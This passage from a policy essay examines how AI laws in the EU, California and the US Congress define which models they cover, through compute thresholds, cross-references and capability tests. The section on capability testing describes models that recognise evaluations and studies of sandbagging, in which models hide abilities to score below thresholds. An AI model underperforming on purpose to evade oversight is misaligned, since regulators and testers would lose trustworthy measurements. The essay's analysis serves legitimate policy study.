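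Schauer's doorman could admit a guide dog despite the rule against dogs, but he seemed to be inventing law when he turned away a bear, which the rule didn't mention. The AI Act gives the Commission express authority to designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. But a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone, so the panel might not hear of a laboratory with 200 customers until one of them used its model to attack a hospital.

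There is no public record of the Commission designating a model below 10^25, so nobody knows how long such a designation would take. The gatekeeper investigations into cloud services took more than a year, but the AI Act does not require a market investigation of that kind.

### California's yearly review

The version of SB 53 that legislators considered in July 2025 had a faster way to correct its definitions. California's attorney general could have updated the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, so that the law would stay "responsive to technological advancements", in the words of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed that power in September, along with the audits, in response to opponents. According to the committee's September analysis, the state's Department of Technology will instead recommend each year whether and how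 to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

The change has some advantages. A regulator who can redefine who must obey a law has a lot of power, and a company planning a training run wants to know its status in advance. Elected legislators answer to voters for where they set the threshold. But legislators can ignore a report, whereas a regulation takes effect even if they do nothing.

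The law also requires the department's recommendations to favor definitions that let developers know before training whether the law covers them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, while a test of dangerous abilities does badly on the first. The department will therefore have a statutory reason to keep the compute threshold, even though it leaves out many of the leading models of 2026.

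Suppose researchers find in March 2027 that a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations is among the best in the world at hacking. The department could describe the problem in its January 2028 report. If legislators passed a bill that year, it would normally take effect on 1 January 2029, almost two years after the discovery. Legislators could act without waiting for the report, and an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote, would take effect at once.

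| Means of correction | Who decides | How quickly | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act: adjust the user threshold | Commission, within a fixed formula | Only after a 5 percent change in population | No |
| AI Act: amend the compute threshold | Commission, unless the Parliament or member states object | Probably under a year | No |
| AI Act: designate a model below the threshold | Commission, sometimes after an alert from the scientific panel | Unknown | No public case |
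| AI Act: exempt a model above the threshold | Commission, on the developer's arguments | Unknown | No public case |
| SB 53: yearly recommendations | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | A year or more | First report due by 1 January 2027 |

### When the source law changes

A cross-reference can correct a category without an amendment. EU drafters generally treat a reference to another law as dynamic, meaning it follows later changes to that law, unless the text provides otherwise. If the Commission designated OpenAI as a gatekeeper, for example, the Data Act's bar on gatekeepers would apply at once, and a driver could no longer have a carmaker send the car's data to OpenAI.

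When an American law refers to a numbered section of another law, courts usually apply that section as it stood when the referring law passed. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court distinguished such references from references to a general body of law, which follow later changes. A 1945 statute had given international organisations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments, and Congress narrowed governments' immunity in 1976. The Court read the 1945 statute as a general reference and held that the organisations' immunity had narrowed too.

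The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier AI bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, takes its definition of artificial intelligence by static reference from section 5002 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. If Congress passed the bill and later widened section 5002 to include simpler statistical software, courts would probably still apply the old wording to the FRONTIER Act. The change would not accidentally give developers new duties, but two federal laws would use the same term in different senses.

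The bill also contains a broken cross-reference. Its definitions are numbered from (1) to (22), but the clause on thresholds refers to them by letter, such as "subsection (l)" for a frontier model. "Frontier model" is the twelfth definition and l is the twelfth letter, so the drafters probably changed the labels from letters to numbers without updating the references. A court could work out the meaning, and the slip is harmless in a draft, but such mistakes are easy to make when one part of a law depends on the labels in another.

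Copying a number, as the states did with 10^26, has the same effect as a static reference. If a state had instead defined frontier models as the models companies had to report under Biden's order, President Trump's revocation of the order would have removed that definition, or at least left it in doubt. The copied number survived the revocation, but the Commerce Department's duty to update it ended.

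SB 53 uses a compromise between the two for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law with reporting rules at least as strict as the state's, and a developer may then follow that law instead. The developer can keep following the federal law as it changes, but the office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules become weaker. This seems sensible for safety law, though it requires the office to keep monitoring them.

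### Tests of what a model can do

Lawmakers could replace the proxy instead of repairing it, by writing a category designed for safety and basing the trigger on a model's measured abilities. They would name a dangerous ability and decide what level of it is unacceptable, such as being able to break into a typical hospital network without human help. Specialists would turn that into a test, such as 40 simulated networks with hidden flaws, and choose the score that brings a model into the category. Testers would remove the model's safeguards, give it suitable tools and try hard to get its best performance. A model that reached the score would face the duties regardless of its training compute, its number of users or its developer's income.

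Under EU law, compute only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act, so it could introduce a test of hacking skill without a new law.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which California's legislators had before them in 2025, would have combined computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. Adding a criterion for ability makes the category larger if a model has to meet only one criterion, but smaller if it has to meet all of them. In the second case, an efficient model that is good at hacking would still fall outside the category because it used too little computing power.

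Developers, government laboratories or private organisations could run the tests. Developers know their models best but have an obvious interest in low scores. A government laboratory has less reason to be lenient and can use secret information about weapons, but outsiders then cannot check its work, as with the classified hacking tests under the June 2026 order. The FRONTIER Act would license private "independent verification organisations" for this kind of work and would have the regulator revoke a licence if new technology made the organisation's methods obsolete. But the bill uses these organisations only for the largest developers, which it has already identified by compute and spending.

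The scores themselves are open to dispute. Suppose a model enters the category if it breaks into half of the 40 networks, and its true success rate is 45 percent. It would still reach 20 or more successes by chance in about 32 tests out of 100. With 400 networks that figure falls to about 2.5 percent, but realistic networks are expensive to build. The testers' choices matter even more. If they allow three independent attempts at each network, the same model breaks into about 83 percent of them, far above the threshold. Half may also not be the right threshold, since a criminal needs to break into only one hospital's network to do harm.

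Test results also come later than a compute estimate, and thieves might steal the weights before the final test. Testing partly trained versions would help, as would a low compute threshold that decided only which developers had to run the tests. The threshold would also answer Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about developers who avoid testing, because it would make testing mandatory.

Some models can also tell that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave several models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then.

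A model that recognises a test can still do its best, as a student can in an exam, but it might hold back. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that a developer can train a model to hide a particular ability unless the user supplies a password. A dishonest developer could do this to a model, and a model might also learn to underperform without anyone intending it. Where a capability trigger depends on the test score, a model that underperformed enough to stay below the threshold would escape every duty attached to the category. Testers can reduce the risk by retraining a copy of the model to do its best on similar tasks, but this takes time and access to the weights.

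### What the federal bills would cover

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act keeps the familiar threshold. Its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, had largely followed the definitions in the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In the FRONTIER Act's July version, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish reports on its models and notify the regulator of serious incidents. Two higher tiers depend on money, counted over the previous three years:

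- A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish a safety plan, hire an auditor every year and register with the regulator.
- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also keep an independent verification organisation on hand to assess it continuously.

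*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the top tier at roughly five companies. It welcomes the new structure because the earlier draft's revenue test would have let a rich laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations. The new structure only partly fixes this. A laboratory that spent $3 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would now have to report, but it would not need a safety plan or an audit, because a large developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. The bill measures the money every month, which improves on SB 53's yearly measurement.

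Under the bill, the regulator may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and must consider doing so at least every two years, but may not lower them. Yet the bill also requires the regulator to choose the level that best captures the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, and to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If the regulator found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, it could publish that finding but could not lower the threshold to cover them.

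The sponsors' aim explains why the threshold can only rise. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, who wants to focus on "only the handful of companies" at the top. Such a threshold guarantees every start-up that the regulator will not extend the law to it. The threshold in the export rule on model weights could also only rise, for reasons that made more sense there.

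The threshold would also limit the government's emergency power. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes orders that suspend a frontier model posing an imminent catastrophic risk, with a right to a hearing and a 45-day limit on provisional orders. These orders include most of what the letter to Anthropic lacked. But they apply only to frontier models, so the government could not use them to suspend a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it was. The bill handles incidents better because developers must report a loss of control even if it injures no one. It would probably have covered the July breach if the models involved were above the threshold.

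The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The senator's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes its target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The two qualities often go together, but a cheap model built for one harmful task can be dangerous without being advanced. Mistakes about scope would also have worse consequences under a licensing law than under SB 53. Companies would have to wait for permission to release harmless models that the law wrongly covered, and could release dangerous models that it wrongly left out without approval.

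Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act a day earlier. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The regulator could also require limits on how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or on what goes into building them. That would restrict compute, which the other laws use to decide whom to supervise.

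Jacobs described the bill as a floor for state laws and as "built to adapt as the technology changes", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It may need to adapt early, because although its emergency powers would take effect almost at once, most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it falls almost fifteenfold in that time, so any compute figure in a law with that delay would be badly out of date when its duties began.

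An older bill would leave the decision to Congress. The 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which also uses a compute threshold, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A joint resolution needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, so the secretary's proposal would have little more force than California's yearly report.

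### California's proposal to cover every AI company

California may widen its own category first. Its Governor published recommendations on 18 November. They include state baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a state power to order the shutdown of a model in an emergency.

SB 53 does not apply to companies whose models stay below 10^26 operations. Standards for all AI companies would end that exemption, and with it the problem of the efficient Claude models. Read literally, they would also apply to a five-person firm with a recipe chatbot. Whether that matters depends on what the standards require. A rule that every developer must protect its users' data would be easy to justify, but requiring outside testing of every model would revive the objection about small firms that first led legislators to adopt thresholds.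 The announcement does not propose a new definition of a frontier model. That task falls to the Department of Technology, which is part of the state agency that prepared the recommendations. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's management of AI risk for years.

Another recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. This category comes from the safety debate and covers the activity that worries people rather than a proxy for it. Its boundary is still unclear, because a developer could say that a human had taken part if one researcher approved each step while the model wrote all the code for its successor and ran the experiments.

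### A ban that may cover today's systems

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to create a new category rather than borrow one from an older law. It would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as any system with one of its listed "precursor" traits. But Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

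A list of precursors is prone to that result. A ban on finished superintelligence would come too late to prevent it, so the bill has to describe something that exists earlier, and the drafters cannot know which present abilities lead there. A broad description may cover ordinary products, while a narrow one may let a developer reach the forbidden system by a route that is not on the list. Anderljung and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 2023 when they included models that "could" be dangerous, but an error would have done less harm because they were proposing safety standards rather than a ban.

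The sponsors' main answer is that the matter is urgent. In an early December Senate speech reported by Newsweek, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged both a pause and a ban. On that view, catching some current systems is acceptable, and catching the most advanced ones is partly the purpose. Casar has put more weight on a smaller target, telling Reason's readers and others in November that a ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would leave most existing products alone, but it would require deciding how much human involvement is enough.
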